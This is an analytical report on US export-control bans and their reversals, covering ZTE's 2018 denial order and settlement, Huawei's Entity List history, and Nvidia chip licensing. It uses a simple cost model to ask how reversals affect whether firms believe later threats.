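# Export-control reversals and the credibility of later threats, from ZTE to Nvidia

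## How an export ban threatens a firm, and when the firm believes the threat

Export controls require a company to get its government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on most commercial technology. Since 2018, it has cut Chinese buyers off from American supply several times and then relented. In April 2018, it imposed a ban of nearly seven years on the telecoms manufacturer ZTE's access to American goods, but lifted it after three months. In 2025, it blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market, but the US government agreed to license those sales later that year.

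American officials had described such bans as matters of national security, which governments do not normally trade away. Other Chinese firms, their American suppliers, Beijing and allied governments were watching. They may have concluded that the next ban will be a bluff, that it will be the start of a negotiation, or that they should stop buying American products where they can. Which conclusion makes sense depends on the type of ban, who could lift it and what it took to lift it.

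In *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, a 2026 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kate Koren, Scott Kennedy, Phil Luck and Ilaria Mazzocco complain that export controls have become bargaining chips. They write that controls were never used this way before, and that Washington adjusted them when an adversary changed its behaviour, technology moved on or a new threat appeared. They date the change to the chip controls of October 2022 and the trade war of 2025. The ZTE settlement doesn't fit that dating well, since it came four years before the chip controls, though ZTE had at least broken the rules and was paying a penalty.

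### What BIS can impose, and who can undo it

The basic tool is the licence requirement. According to BIS guidance to industry (2024), whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the use and the user. Officials then judge the application against a review policy that BIS has set in advance. The policy may be a presumption of denial, under which they refuse the licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, or case-by-case review, which has no default answer.

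License review policy affects whether companies apply at all. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H20, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. The agency expected about 100 extra applications a year, because companies apply more readily when they have a real chance of approval. That figure is an estimate for a paperwork budget and deserves little weight, but it is hard to doubt that applications would increase.

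A licence still gives a company only weak protection. BIS's *Part 764*, which covers enforcement, makes every licence subject to revision, suspension or revocation. In 2025, according to CSIS, Washington suspended licences it had already issued for machine tools and aviation equipment. A company can also lose a sale while waiting for a licence, even if its application is never refused. In a CSIS survey of semiconductor and information-technology companies in March 2026, 56 percent reported review times averaging more than 180 days.

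A denial order is much harsher and targets a named firm. Its standard terms bar the firm from taking any part in a transaction involving items under US export rules, including negotiating for them or applying for a licence. Anyone else who acts against the order also commits a violation. BIS can impose a denial order as punishment, in a case that its enforcement officials open with a charging letter, or temporarily, to prevent a violation it thinks is imminent. It can also issue an order but suspend it while the firm is on probation. ZTE's order was suspended in this way until April 2018, when BIS activated it. The ban took effect immediately and was set to last until March 2025, according to *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018), which the law firm Covington wrote for its clients.

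BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated in November 2025) describe the Entity List as a licence requirement rather than a ban. An American company may still deal with a listed firm on terms that vary from entry to entry, although licence applications usually face a presumption of denial. BIS first published the list in 1997 to flag foreign buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction, and has since widened the grounds to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A firm can be listed without having broken any US export rule.

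An is-informed letter lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a particular company without publishing a rule. The letter states which items it covers, how to apply for a licence and how BIS will review applications. A company that ignores it faces the same penalties as for any other breach of export controls. BIS sent these letters to chip companies in 2022, before it published its rule that October. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), a lawyer named Fischer objected that the letters cover items that aren't on any published control list and don't treat every company equally. In 2025 BIS used the letters to control chip-design software, but dropped those controls within weeks. It also used them for ethane, a raw material for plastics that, according to Koren and her colleagues, has no clear relevance to national security.

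BIS's foreign direct product rules extend US controls beyond goods from America to things that a factory abroad makes with American technology, software or equipment. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* come in several versions, some tied to a destination and some to a listed buyer. For example, BIS can claim authority over chips from a plant in Taiwan if the plant depends on an essential machine derived from specified US technology and the seller knows that a certain kind of listed firm is buying the chips. The seller still has to work out separately whether the sale needs a licence. BIS asserted this sort of authority over Dutch lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, until the Dutch government brought in comparable controls.

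Some of these measures take much more agreement to undo than others. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* assigns Entity List decisions to a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate. BIS can undo most of the other measures alone or nearly alone.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can change it | Formal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published licence rule, including a foreign direct product rule | Everyone who handles the items | BIS, normally after other agencies review the text | Day of publication, with no public comment period |
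| Is-informed letter | The company that receives it | BIS | On receipt |
| Entity List entry | Everyone who supplies the listed firm | The committee: a majority adds a name, only a unanimous vote removes or modifies one | Vote within 30 days unless all members agree to wait; effect on publication |
| Denial order | The named firm and anyone who deals with it | BIS's head of export enforcement | Day of signature |

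On paper, then, the Entity List is the hardest of these restrictions to leave. A single department can block a removal, and the listed firm stays restricted while it waits. But a department that loses a vote can appeal through two higher boards to the President, and BIS can license trade with a firm that is still on the list. For the other instruments, the obstacles are more political than procedural. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China in return for a 25 percent fee. Thirty-eight days later, on 15 January 2026, BIS published the rule that put this into effect, according to a law-firm note on JD Supra.

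### Who draws a lesson

The target of a threat is the firm or state whose conduct Washington wants to change. Others usually learn from what happens too.

The foreign buyer stands to lose its supply and needs to know whether good behaviour will protect it. The American exporter must apply for the licence, and a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison, so it obeys the ban whether or not it believes the ban will last. But it still has to decide whether to keep factory capacity and staff for a customer who may be cut off in April and return in July. ZTE's three months under the ban unsettled its American suppliers, according to *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018), an alert from the law firm Wiley, and when the ban ended several members of Congress wanted it back.

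The buyer's government, unlike either company, can trade assets the firm does not own for relief from the controls. According to CSIS, China agreed in June 2025 to license exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and Washington lifted its new controls in exchange. A Chinese chip designer that had lost its American software that spring therefore got it back without changing its own conduct or being asked to.

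So Beijing and the chip designer can draw opposite lessons from the same event. Beijing may learn that it can use rare earths to win relief, while the chip designer learns that its access to software depends on a dispute in which it has no say.

### What a reversal can consist of

A reversal here means lifting, suspending or relicensing a restriction soon after BIS imposed it. The cases since 2018 differ in kind, and people who argue about their lesson are often thinking of different cases.

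ZTE's ban was a punishment that ended in a settlement. The company had admitted violations and BIS set terms for lifting the ban. *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) records that ZTE met them. Onlookers mostly learn from this what the penalty is for getting caught. They have little reason to conclude that BIS has stopped enforcing its rules, just as people don't assume that prosecutors who settle cases have stopped prosecuting.

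Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, but BIS softened the listing with temporary permissions and individual licences that let some suppliers keep supplying the company. BIS can ease restrictions this way without announcing that it has lifted anything, and it can tighten them again by letting the permissions lapse.

In Nvidia's case, Washington changed a rule about sales that had been lawful. No buyer had to admit wrongdoing, and no penalty was due. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, defended the H200 rule in a BIS press release by saying that controls should evolve with technology. Koren and her colleagues count this among the legitimate reasons for adjusting controls. But an official would give the same reason if the real one were the 25 percent fee, and an outsider can't easily tell which it is.

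### Threats and assurances

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat has to contain a promise not to punish someone who complies. "One more step and I shoot" gives a man a reason to stop only if he believes he won't be shot once he does.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), build a theory on that remark. Threat credibility is how likely the target thinks it is to be punished if it defies the demand, and assurance credibility is how likely it thinks it is to be spared if it complies. When threat credibility is low, defiance seems safe. When assurance credibility is low, compliance seems useless, and the target resists to keep whatever it still has. One of their cases is Saddam Hussein, who in 2002–3 had little reason to give way if Washington meant to remove him regardless.

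In this theory, a stronger state's threats are more credible because it can punish more easily, but its assurances are less credible because it can also return more easily with a second demand. The theory leaves open which effect is larger. A state can make its assurances more credible by earning a reputation for restraint, which it does by leaving alone those who gave in to it before. Cebul and his colleagues argue that a state can build this reputation without weakening its threats. Their evidence is a survey experiment, and their cases are wars and nuclear programmes, so applying the theory to chip buyers is an analogy. It seems a fair one, because American control of the tools for making advanced chips makes a ban easy to impose and a further ban easy to imagine.

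Restraint in this sense is different from leniency. When BIS lets off a firm that broke the rules, a firm that kept them learns very little about whether BIS will leave it alone. It may learn that BIS keeps its bargains, since BIS promised to lift the ban on ZTE once ZTE paid and then did so, but that assurance is for a firm already being punished.

A law-abiding firm also has reason to worry. By the CSIS count, BIS added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List in 2014–2018 and 50 a year in 2019–2022, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. These figures overstate the danger to a law-abiding firm, because many of the companies added later had helped Russia evade controls. The "affiliates" rule of September 2025 is more relevant, because it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, regardless of their own conduct. Washington suspended the rule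 for a year that autumn as part of a truce with Beijing.

### When complying pays

A small calculation shows how these beliefs combine. It is this report's own illustration, and the numbers in it are invented.

Call the cost of complying c. Let p be the firm's estimate of the chance of a ban if it defies, and q its estimate of the chance of a ban even if it complies. So p is threat credibility, and assurance credibility is 1 − q. Let E be the loss that the firm expects from a ban once it has one. A firm that defies expects to lose pE. A firm that complies pays c for certain and still expects to lose qE. Complying is the cheaper course when c + qE is less than pE, which rearranges to:

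c < (p − q) × E

Reversals enter through E. Suppose BIS lifts a share r of its bans at a relief price S, meaning whatever the firm gives up to get out, and suppose a lasting ban costs the firm L. Then:

E = rS + (1 − r)L

Set L at 100, p at 0.5 and c at 20, and vary the rest.

| Case | q | r | S | E | (p − q) × E | The firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS never lifts a ban | 0.05 | 0 | none | 100 | 45 | complies |
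| BIS lifts most bans cheaply | 0.05 | 0.8 | 10 | 28 | 12.6 | defies |
| BIS lifts most bans at a high price | 0.05 | 0.8 | 60 | 68 | 30.6 | complies |
| BIS never lifts a ban, but often bans the compliant | 0.4 | 0 | none | 100 | 10 | defies |

In the second row p is unchanged, so the firm still fully believes that BIS will impose the ban, but the ban would not hurt it enough to make it comply. People who call a reversed threat "less credible" usually mean this, and it would be more exact to say that the threatened ban would cost the firm less. The third row has just as many reversals and the firm complies, so the frequency of reversals doesn't determine whether a firm complies unless the price is also known. With four bans in five lifted, the firm switches from defying to complying when S passes about 31. In the last row BIS is as tough as it could be, and the firm still does better by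 defying it.

Real values are hard to find. ZTE (2018), protesting against its ban, reported spending more than $50 million on export compliance in 2017, which gives one value for c. S is hard to estimate because it has to include the business a firm loses while it waits for relief as well as any fine. It also depends on who makes the concessions. If Beijing trades rare earths for the relief, China may give up a lot and the firm almost nothing, in which case the firm belongs in the second row however much its government gave up.

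A defender of negotiable controls would object that the test treats p and r as separate, because an agency that knows it can reverse a ban may be quicker to impose one. In the second row, p would have to rise from 0.5 to about 0.76 before the firm complied again. That is a large increase, but not an absurd one if officials had previously thought a ban too destructive to use.

The test also assumes that the firm faces a demand it can meet. A Chinese company that wants to buy a controlled chip for ordinary business faces the same rule however it behaves, so p equals q and the right-hand side is zero. Any demand behind such a control must be directed at the Chinese government.

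In that position, the firm can hedge by spending money on substitutes, stockpiles or other suppliers in case BIS cuts it off. Hedging lowers L. If L falls from 100 to 40 in the first row, where BIS never lifts a ban, the right-hand side falls from 45 to 18, and a firm that used to comply no longer has reason to.

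## ZTE in 2018: the ban and the settlement that ended it

ZTE could have met the US demands, which were to stop sending American equipment to Iran and North Korea, as US law required, and to tell investigators the truth about what it had already sent. By the time BIS banned the company in April 2018, ZTE had admitted 380 violations, paid $892 million and signed a settlement that made the ban the penalty for further violations.

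### The violations and the first settlement

Between January 2010 and January 2016, ZTE shipped about $32 million of American goods to Iran without licences, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million* (2017). Two Iranian network contracts, each worth hundreds of millions of dollars, depended on these goods. ZTE's managers knew the shipments were illegal. In 2011, four of them signed a memo proposing "isolation companies", which would supply the American parts to hide ZTE's involvement. ZTE paused the shipments after Reuters reported on its Iranian sales in March 2012, but had resumed them by November 2013, while the federal investigation was still under way. It also shipped telecoms equipment to North Korea.

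ZTE made things worse by covering up its later sales to Iran. It assigned about 13 employees to remove records of the sales from its databases before forensic accountants could see them, and the employees' emails were automatically deleted every night. ZTE's outside lawyers, who knew nothing of this, assured the government that the sales had stopped. Evasion of this kind accounts for 96 of the 380 violations.

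In March 2016, BIS put ZTE on the Entity List. According to the Benton Institute's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S., Plead Guilty* (2017), the threat of losing American components led the company to negotiate. Within weeks BIS issued a temporary licence that let suppliers keep shipping while ZTE cooperated, and a year later it took the company off the list. So before the 2018 ban, ZTE had already seen BIS impose a supply cutoff and then relax it in return for cooperation.

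The March 2017 settlement set a combined penalty of $1.19 billion. ZTE paid $892 million of that: $361 million to BIS, about $430 million in the criminal case and about $101 million to the Treasury. BIS suspended the remaining $300 million, along with a seven-year denial order, on the condition that ZTE kept to the terms.

### The false letters

One term required ZTE to answer BIS's questions truthfully. As the law firm Akin Gump described the deal, ZTE had promised to dismiss four senior employees and discipline 35 others. It described the discipline in a letter to the government in November 2016, and in another in July 2017 it confirmed that it had carried out the measures against nine named people.

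On 2 February 2018, BIS asked for a status report on everyone mentioned in the two letters, including their pay and bonuses. ZTE's lawyers called on 6 March to say the letters contained false statements. The company had sent the promised reprimands only about a month after BIS asked, and all but one of the employees concerned had received their 2016 bonuses. The complaint did not cover the four dismissals.

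The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, signed on 15 April 2018, explains why BIS chose the ban over the suspended $300 million fine. BIS reasoned that the fine was unlikely to persuade ZTE to tell the truth when an earlier $892 million had not.

ZTE argued that lying would have made no sense, because it would have meant risking a $300 million fine and a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" to avoid sending letters of reprimand and reducing some bonuses. It asked for time to finish an internal investigation, but Richard Majauskas, the acting head of export enforcement, refused. He wrote that ZTE had taken illogical risks throughout the case and that its reasons were irrelevant.

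ZTE's reasons matter for judging whether the threat was credible. ZTE understood how much the ban would hurt. It may have thought that nobody would check, or the managers who should have punished their colleagues may have cared more about those colleagues than about a risk to the company. Under either explanation, ZTE could still have believed that BIS would act once it knew. The chance of a ban, p in the earlier calculation, is the chance of being caught multiplied by the chance of enforcement after that. In ZTE's case, the chance of being caught was probably the lower of the two, since the truth came out only when BIS asked for the paperwork.

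### Why the company stopped

ZTE had done little to reduce its dependence on American suppliers. According to a law-firm note on JD Supra, American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in its products, including Qualcomm chips and Corning glass for its phones. That share understates the dependence, because a phone can't be sold without its processor.

Wiley's *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018) notes that the order covered even common off-the-shelf components and commercial software. The order also covered updates and patches, so it affected the phone networks ZTE had already built for customers as well as the equipment it had yet to sell.

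On 6 May, ZTE said it had applied to the Commerce Department to suspend the ban. Late on 9 May, 24 days after the order, it announced that its "major operating activities" had ceased (Chan, 2018, *China's ZTE stops major operations following US export ban*, Associated Press).

### Trump's intervention

On 13 May, President Trump wrote that he and President Xi were working on a way to get ZTE back into business quickly, and that he had told the Commerce Department to get it done. He explained, "Too many jobs in China lost." According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018), he did this against the advice of American law enforcement and intelligence officials. A day later he added that ZTE bought many of its parts from American companies, and tied the matter to the larger trade deal he was negotiating with China and to his relationship with Xi.

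The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts ban on ZTE after the Chinese firm pays $1.4-billion penalty* (2018) reports that Trump also presented the rethink as a personal favour to Xi, and that Beijing had made lifting the ban a key demand. None of these reasons concerned whether ZTE had lied to BIS. The administration addressed ZTE's conduct later in May, when it said the company could survive if it paid a new fine, changed its management and gave security guarantees.

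### What ZTE gave up

ZTE and BIS signed a new agreement on 7 June, and BIS approved it the next day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* (2018) contains these main terms:

| Term | What ZTE accepted | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $1 billion to the Commerce Department | Within 60 days |
| Escrow | $400 million in an American bank, which BIS can seize if ZTE breaks the terms | Within 90 days, then held for ten years |
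| Leadership | New boards at ZTE and its subsidiary ZTE Kangxun; dismissal of everyone at or above senior vice president and of any other executive responsible for the misconduct | Within 30 days |
| Monitoring | A compliance coordinator whom BIS chooses and ZTE pays, with a staff of at least six expected and wide access to people and records | Ten years |
| New denial order | A ten-year ban, suspended while ZTE complies | Ten years of probation |

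BIS required only that ZTE pay $1 billion and place $400 million in escrow before it would lift the ban. The other terms were conditions of probation, which BIS could enforce afterwards. ZTE paid the $1 billion and replaced its board in June, and in early July BIS allowed some transactions to resume until 1 August. After the two sides settled the escrow arrangements, ZTE deposited the $400 million, and BIS lifted the ban on 13 July, 89 days after imposing it.

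Some of the smaller terms were unusual. ZTE had to tell BIS in detail how much of the company the Chinese government owned and controlled, and hold two public symposia in China on complying with American export rules. It also agreed to let US officials check in China how it used American goods, with checks on recent transactions falling outside the existing understanding between the two governments. Beijing presumably had to tolerate the checks, so the Chinese side gave up a little more than ZTE's money.

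Official documents and news reports give different totals for the penalty. The $1.4 billion in the headlines counts only the new money, the $1 billion payment and the $400 million in escrow. The agreement imposes a civil penalty of $1.761 billion because it replaced the 2017 BIS penalty and includes the $361 million ZTE had already paid towards that earlier penalty. Wiley's figure of $2.29 billion adds everything ZTE paid to all agencies in 2017 to the $1.4 billion. On those figures, ZTE had permanently paid out about $1.89 billion, which excludes the escrow.

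It is unclear whether ZTE ever paid the $300 million fine that BIS had suspended in 2017. The federal judge who oversaw ZTE's criminal probation later wrote that his court had imposed the fine in October 2018. But the June agreement had already replaced the penalty that included the $300 million, and it doesn't list the sum separately. If ZTE did pay it, the cash total comes to about $2.19 billion.

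ZTE lost business on top of what it paid for relief. The Los Angeles Times put the expected losses from the ban at $3 billion or more. That estimate may have been too high, since ZTE later reported a net loss of about 7 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion) for all of 2018, including the penalty. Even so, the company lost far more than it would have spent sending the letters and cutting the bonuses.

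### The attempt in Congress to restore the ban

Members of both parties thought ZTE had got off too lightly, and they responded by proposing amendments to the annual defence bill. An early amendment from Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, would have stopped Trump from easing the penalties until he certified that ZTE had obeyed American law for a year. After the Commerce Department announced its deal, Van Hollen joined the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer in proposing to reinstate the penalties. The President would have had to certify to Congress that certain conditions had been met before lifting them again.

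On 18 June, the Senate voted 85 to 10 for the defence bill containing the ZTE provision, which would have restored the ban. ZTE had agreed to pay $1 billion to have the ban lifted, and paid it that same month. The margin is weak evidence of support for the provision, because senators were voting on the whole military budget.

According to *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE*, the bill the House passed had broader limits on government purchases of ZTE equipment but would have left the Commerce settlement alone. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped the reinstatement in July and kept the purchasing limits. The law Trump signed on 13 August barred federal agencies from buying ZTE or Huawei equipment and from contracting with companies that relied on it.

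Congress restricted ZTE's sales in the United States but not its purchases there. Senator Mark Warner, for one, had raised broad national security concerns about ZTE, and keeping its equipment out of government networks partly addresses them. But barring the government from buying that equipment does not punish the company for shipping routers to Iran or lying about it afterwards.

### ZTE on probation

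After the settlement, ZTE had two overseers. The coordinator reported to BIS and to ZTE's board and chief executive, while a separate monitor from the 2017 plea deal reported to a federal court in Texas. In October 2018 that court found that the false letters had violated ZTE's criminal probation and extended the probation by two years, to March 2022.

Cooperation improved for a while. In March 2021 a grand jury in Georgia indicted Jianjun Yu, who had run a ZTE laboratory in New Jersey, for conspiracy to commit visa fraud. Prosecutors alleged that he brought Chinese scientists into the country on visas for research at Georgia Tech and put them to work in his lab, more than 850 miles away. ZTE did not tell the court about the case.

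Judge Ed Kinkeade of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas held a hearing in March 2022. In his ruling, *United States of America v. ZTE Corporation* (2022), he found the conspiracy allegations true and held ZTE responsible for Yu's part in the scheme. He applied the lower standard of proof used for probation, and no jury had convicted the company. He credited ZTE with real progress, since it had started with almost no compliance programme, but summed up its compliance record as "sometimes".

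He also said that the executives whom BIS forced out had picked their own successors. The monitor reported that many of the old executives were still involved in ZTE's subsidiaries. Payments supporting the visa scheme continued into 2019, months after the dismissals. The Justice Department said that BIS's coordinator should look into the monitor's other concerns, which included a failure to correct improper exports of controlled goods.

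Even so, Kinkeade let the probation end. ZTE had already served the five-year maximum and paid the largest fine the law allowed, and it was unclear whether he could sentence it again. The company still had to obey the Commerce settlement (Fox Business, *China's ZTE exits probation after US court ruling*, 2022). In a letter to the Commerce and Justice departments, Rubio (2022), then a Republican senator, cited the judge's verdict and complained of ZTE's continued noncompliance.

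The judge's finding appears to have given BIS grounds to seize the $400 million or activate the ten-year ban. The 2018 agreement makes obeying the criminal plea deal a condition of ZTE's probation with BIS, and the plea deal forbade ZTE and its subsidiaries to commit any federal felony. BIS didn't reimpose the ban, and ZTE was still buying from Qualcomm, Intel and AMD in December 2025, according to the Reuters report *China's ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US* (Freifeld and Lynch, 2025). BIS may have had good reasons for restraint, since visa fraud differs from the export violations that the agreement was meant to prevent. But the episode is some evidence that BIS treats the suspended ban as a last resort, and ZTE could reasonably draw the same conclusion.

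Freifeld and Lynch also reported a new Justice Department investigation into whether ZTE had bribed foreign officials to win contracts in South America and elsewhere. Their sources said a settlement might cost ZTE more than $1 billion, possibly $2 billion or more. The latest suspected act dated from 2018, and one source said the Commerce Department was reviewing the same facts to see whether ZTE had broken its 2018 agreement. The sources also said any settlement would need Beijing's approval, which could again draw the Chinese government into an American enforcement case. ZTE appears not to have settled by December 2026.

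The only new American penalty since then is tiny. In August 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, proposed a penalty of $188,491 in a case against ZTE and the Chinese radio maker Hytera (*Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture and Order*, 2026).

The settlement that rescued ZTE put it on probation with BIS until June 2028, more than three years after the original ban would have expired in March 2025. If BIS activated the settlement's suspended order in 2027, ZTE could be cut off until 2037.

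### Punishment and concession

The ban was a punishment. BIS imposed it under a settlement ZTE had signed, for false statements ZTE admitted making, and the order contains nothing about trade. Most of the June terms were also punishment. They were much harsher than the $300 million fine that BIS had dismissed as useless in April. The compliance coordinator addressed the underlying problem, which was that BIS had no way of knowing whether ZTE was telling the truth.

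The decision to lift the ban after three months is much harder to explain as law enforcement. In April, BIS had refused to wait for ZTE to finish an internal investigation. It signed a new settlement 25 days after the President told the Commerce Department to get ZTE back into business. By then, he had also publicly connected the matter to a trade deal. It is difficult to believe that BIS would have moved so quickly on its own, though it might eventually have settled anyway. It had allowed ZTE to make a further submission after the ban took effect, and an agency whose penalty is about to put a company out of business often has reason to look for a smaller one.

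If the timing was a concession to Beijing, the United States had gained little from it by the day the ban ended. The Los Angeles Times reported that the trade talks had stalled since June. Another Chinese company caught lying to BIS might expect to pay penalties on the scale of ZTE's, but it could count on having a ban lifted in three months only if Beijing cared enough about the company to ask for that.

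## Huawei since 2019: a listing with exemptions that was later tightened

On 29 June 2019, six weeks after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, Trump met Xi at the G20 summit in Osaka. He then announced that American firms could keep selling goods to Huawei if they posed no great national security problem, and wrote that he had agreed to this at the request of Xi and of American technology companies. BIS had lifted its ban on ZTE two months after Trump intervened for that company in 2018. Huawei is still on the list in December 2026, and the restrictions are much tighter than they were at the time of the summit.

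Huawei had about eight times ZTE's revenue in 2018. It makes phones and network equipment, and its subsidiary HiSilicon designs chips. In 2019 Huawei relied on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips other firms design, to manufacture HiSilicon's best chips.

### The grounds for the listing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei and 68 foreign affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) gives as its main ground a New York indictment that accused Huawei of supplying Iran with American goods and financial services without a licence and deceiving the Treasury about it. BIS included the affiliates because it thought Huawei would otherwise buy through them. In its stated grounds, BIS did not mention spying or the 5G mobile networks that Huawei was selling around the world.

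The accusations against Huawei resembled those against ZTE, but Huawei denied them and had not signed a settlement. Its listing had no end date and no fine, and BIS never published terms that Huawei could meet to get off the list.

The listing also left more business legal than ZTE's denial order had. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) confirmed in guidance that suppliers could sell to Huawei's offices in the United States under some conditions. They could also take payment for lawful shipments and accept returned goods, but needed a licence to send a repaired item back. Like the denial order, the listing covered only items subject to US rules, and suppliers soon worked out which of their products were not. The memory-chip maker Micron told investors in June 2019 that it had resumed some shipments to Huawei on that basis.

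### Exemptions for Huawei's customers

Four days after the listing, BIS issued a temporary general licence, which is a permission that any company can use without applying. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019), it covered four activities:

- maintaining networks that were already running, under contracts signed by 16 May
- updating and repairing phones already on sale
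- telling Huawei about security flaws in its equipment
- working with Huawei on 5G standards in international bodies

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the limited exemptions would give operators time to make other arrangements and his department time to settle on long-term measures, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019). The exemptions did not let Huawei buy chips for new products.

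BIS extended the licence several times. In August 2019 Ross said he was giving customers "a little more time to wean themselves off", and he listed 46 more affiliates the same day. The Lincoln Daily News headline, *U.S. grants Huawei another 90 days to buy from American suppliers*, made the licence sound much broader than it was. In November the U.S. Department of Commerce (2019) justified another extension by pointing to carriers in remote parts of America that still used Huawei equipment. In May 2020 it granted a last 90 days and warned users to prepare for the licence to end, the transport trade outlet AJOT reported. BIS let the licence lapse that August.

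These extensions mostly protected rural American phone companies, so they are poor evidence that Washington was softening its stance on Huawei. Trump's announcement in Osaka is better evidence, because it concerned new sales. In July 2019 Ross said that BIS would license sales that did not threaten national security, but that Huawei would stay on the list and officials would still presume denial. The first approvals came in November. Outsiders couldn't tell how much they were worth. FreightWaves' *Feds begin approving some export licenses for Huawei* quotes Paul DiVecchio, an export consultant, as saying the approved goods "could be paper clips".

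Trump gave further signs that the restrictions on Huawei were negotiable. He had said in May 2019 that a trade deal might include the company. In February 2020, after the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were considering tighter chip controls, he tweeted that the United States would not become a difficult place to buy from, "including for the always used National Security excuse". Bown (2020) cautioned in *Export Controls* that Trump's tweets had never guaranteed policy. BIS tightened the controls three months after the tweets.

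### The rules of May and August 2020

Until then, BIS's export controls did not cover Huawei's most advanced chips. HiSilicon designed them in China and TSMC made them in Taiwan, so neither the design nor the chip counted as American, even though TSMC's factories used American machines.

On 15 May 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2020) extended its foreign direct product rule to Huawei and its listed affiliates. TSMC now needed a licence to use American equipment to make chips Huawei had designed, if it knew the chips were going to Huawei. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, such as Taiwan's MediaTek. In August BIS extended the rule to any foreign chip made with the specified American technology, whoever had designed it, if Huawei was buying it or it was going into a Huawei product.

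BIS gave suppliers 120 days to ship chips that were already in production in May 2020. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September 2020, 16 months after Huawei was listed, whereas ZTE had shut down its main operations 24 days after its ban.

### Stockpiles and lost sales

Huawei used those 16 months to prepare. The day after the listing, HiSilicon's president, He Tingbo, told staff that the company had spent years developing backup chips in case it lost its American suppliers. Huawei's inventories rose from about 97 billion yuan at the end of 2018 to about 167 billion a year later. After the May 2020 rule, it ordered as many chips as TSMC could deliver before the deadline.

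The stockpile only delayed the damage. When Huawei ran out of the Kirin 9000, its best phone processor, it had to use a 4G-only version of Qualcomm's Snapdragon 888, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. gives some Huawei and SMIC suppliers the green light*. In November 2020 Huawei sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, which could then buy chips as a separate company. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, expected phone revenue to fall by at least $30 billion to $40 billion in 2021, according to a headline in the Deccan Herald.

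Huawei's annual revenue follows the 2020 rules much more closely than the 2019 listing:

| Year | US restrictions | Revenue, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None specific to Huawei's purchases | 721 |
| 2019 | Listing, with exemptions | 859 |
| 2020 | Foreign direct product rules in May and August | 891 |
| 2021 | First full year under those rules | 637 |
| 2022 | Same rules, with licences for less advanced goods | 642 |
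| 2023 | BIS reportedly stops granting new licences | 704 |
| 2024 | BIS revokes some existing licences | 862 |
| 2025 | Listing and 2020 rules still in force | 881 |

Huawei's revenue grew by 19 percent in 2019, the year of the listing, so anyone who judged the Entity List by that year's results would have thought it fairly harmless. Revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, partly because Huawei no longer owned Honor, which it had sold because of the controls.

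### The supplier licences

Even after the August rule, BIS let a good deal of trade continue. It reviewed some applications case by case when the goods were for products below the 5G level. International Trade Insights (2023) gives 4G and Wi-Fi items as examples and names Qualcomm and Intel among the companies that received permission in 2020.

Between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021, BIS approved 113 of 169 licence applications involving Huawei, according to figures that Congress released in October 2021 and Foley Hoag reported in *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*. The approved licences were worth $61.4 billion. BIS denied only two applications, worth $57 million, and returned 48, worth $29.8 billion, without a decision. Foley Hoag's approval rate of 69 percent excludes six applications whose outcome it doesn't give. Including them lowers the rate to 67 percent.

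These figures make the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) look more generous than it was. Foley Hoag suggests that companies probably applied only when they expected approval and that some withdrew applications that met opposition. BIS's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) explains that licences generally last four years, that the values are suppliers' estimates and that suppliers leave many licences partly unused. Spread evenly over four years, $61.4 billion is at most about $15 billion a year. Some of that was for goods that Huawei would never receive, because the 2020 rules could require a licence for test equipment in a foreign factory that made parts for Huawei. BIS says the approvals also covered office furniture and exercise equipment.

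BIS appears to have been stricter with large deals. From 2018 to 2023, it approved 67 percent of applications involving listed Chinese firms, but only 38 percent by dollar value. BIS doesn't give this comparison for Huawei alone.

Even so, Huawei's suppliers had far more success getting licenses than a presumption of denial would suggest. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), complained to BIS in March 2023 that it seemed to deny "few if any licenses" for Huawei. By then, Reuters had reported that BIS had stopped granting new ones, though the head of BIS said only that the policy was under assessment.

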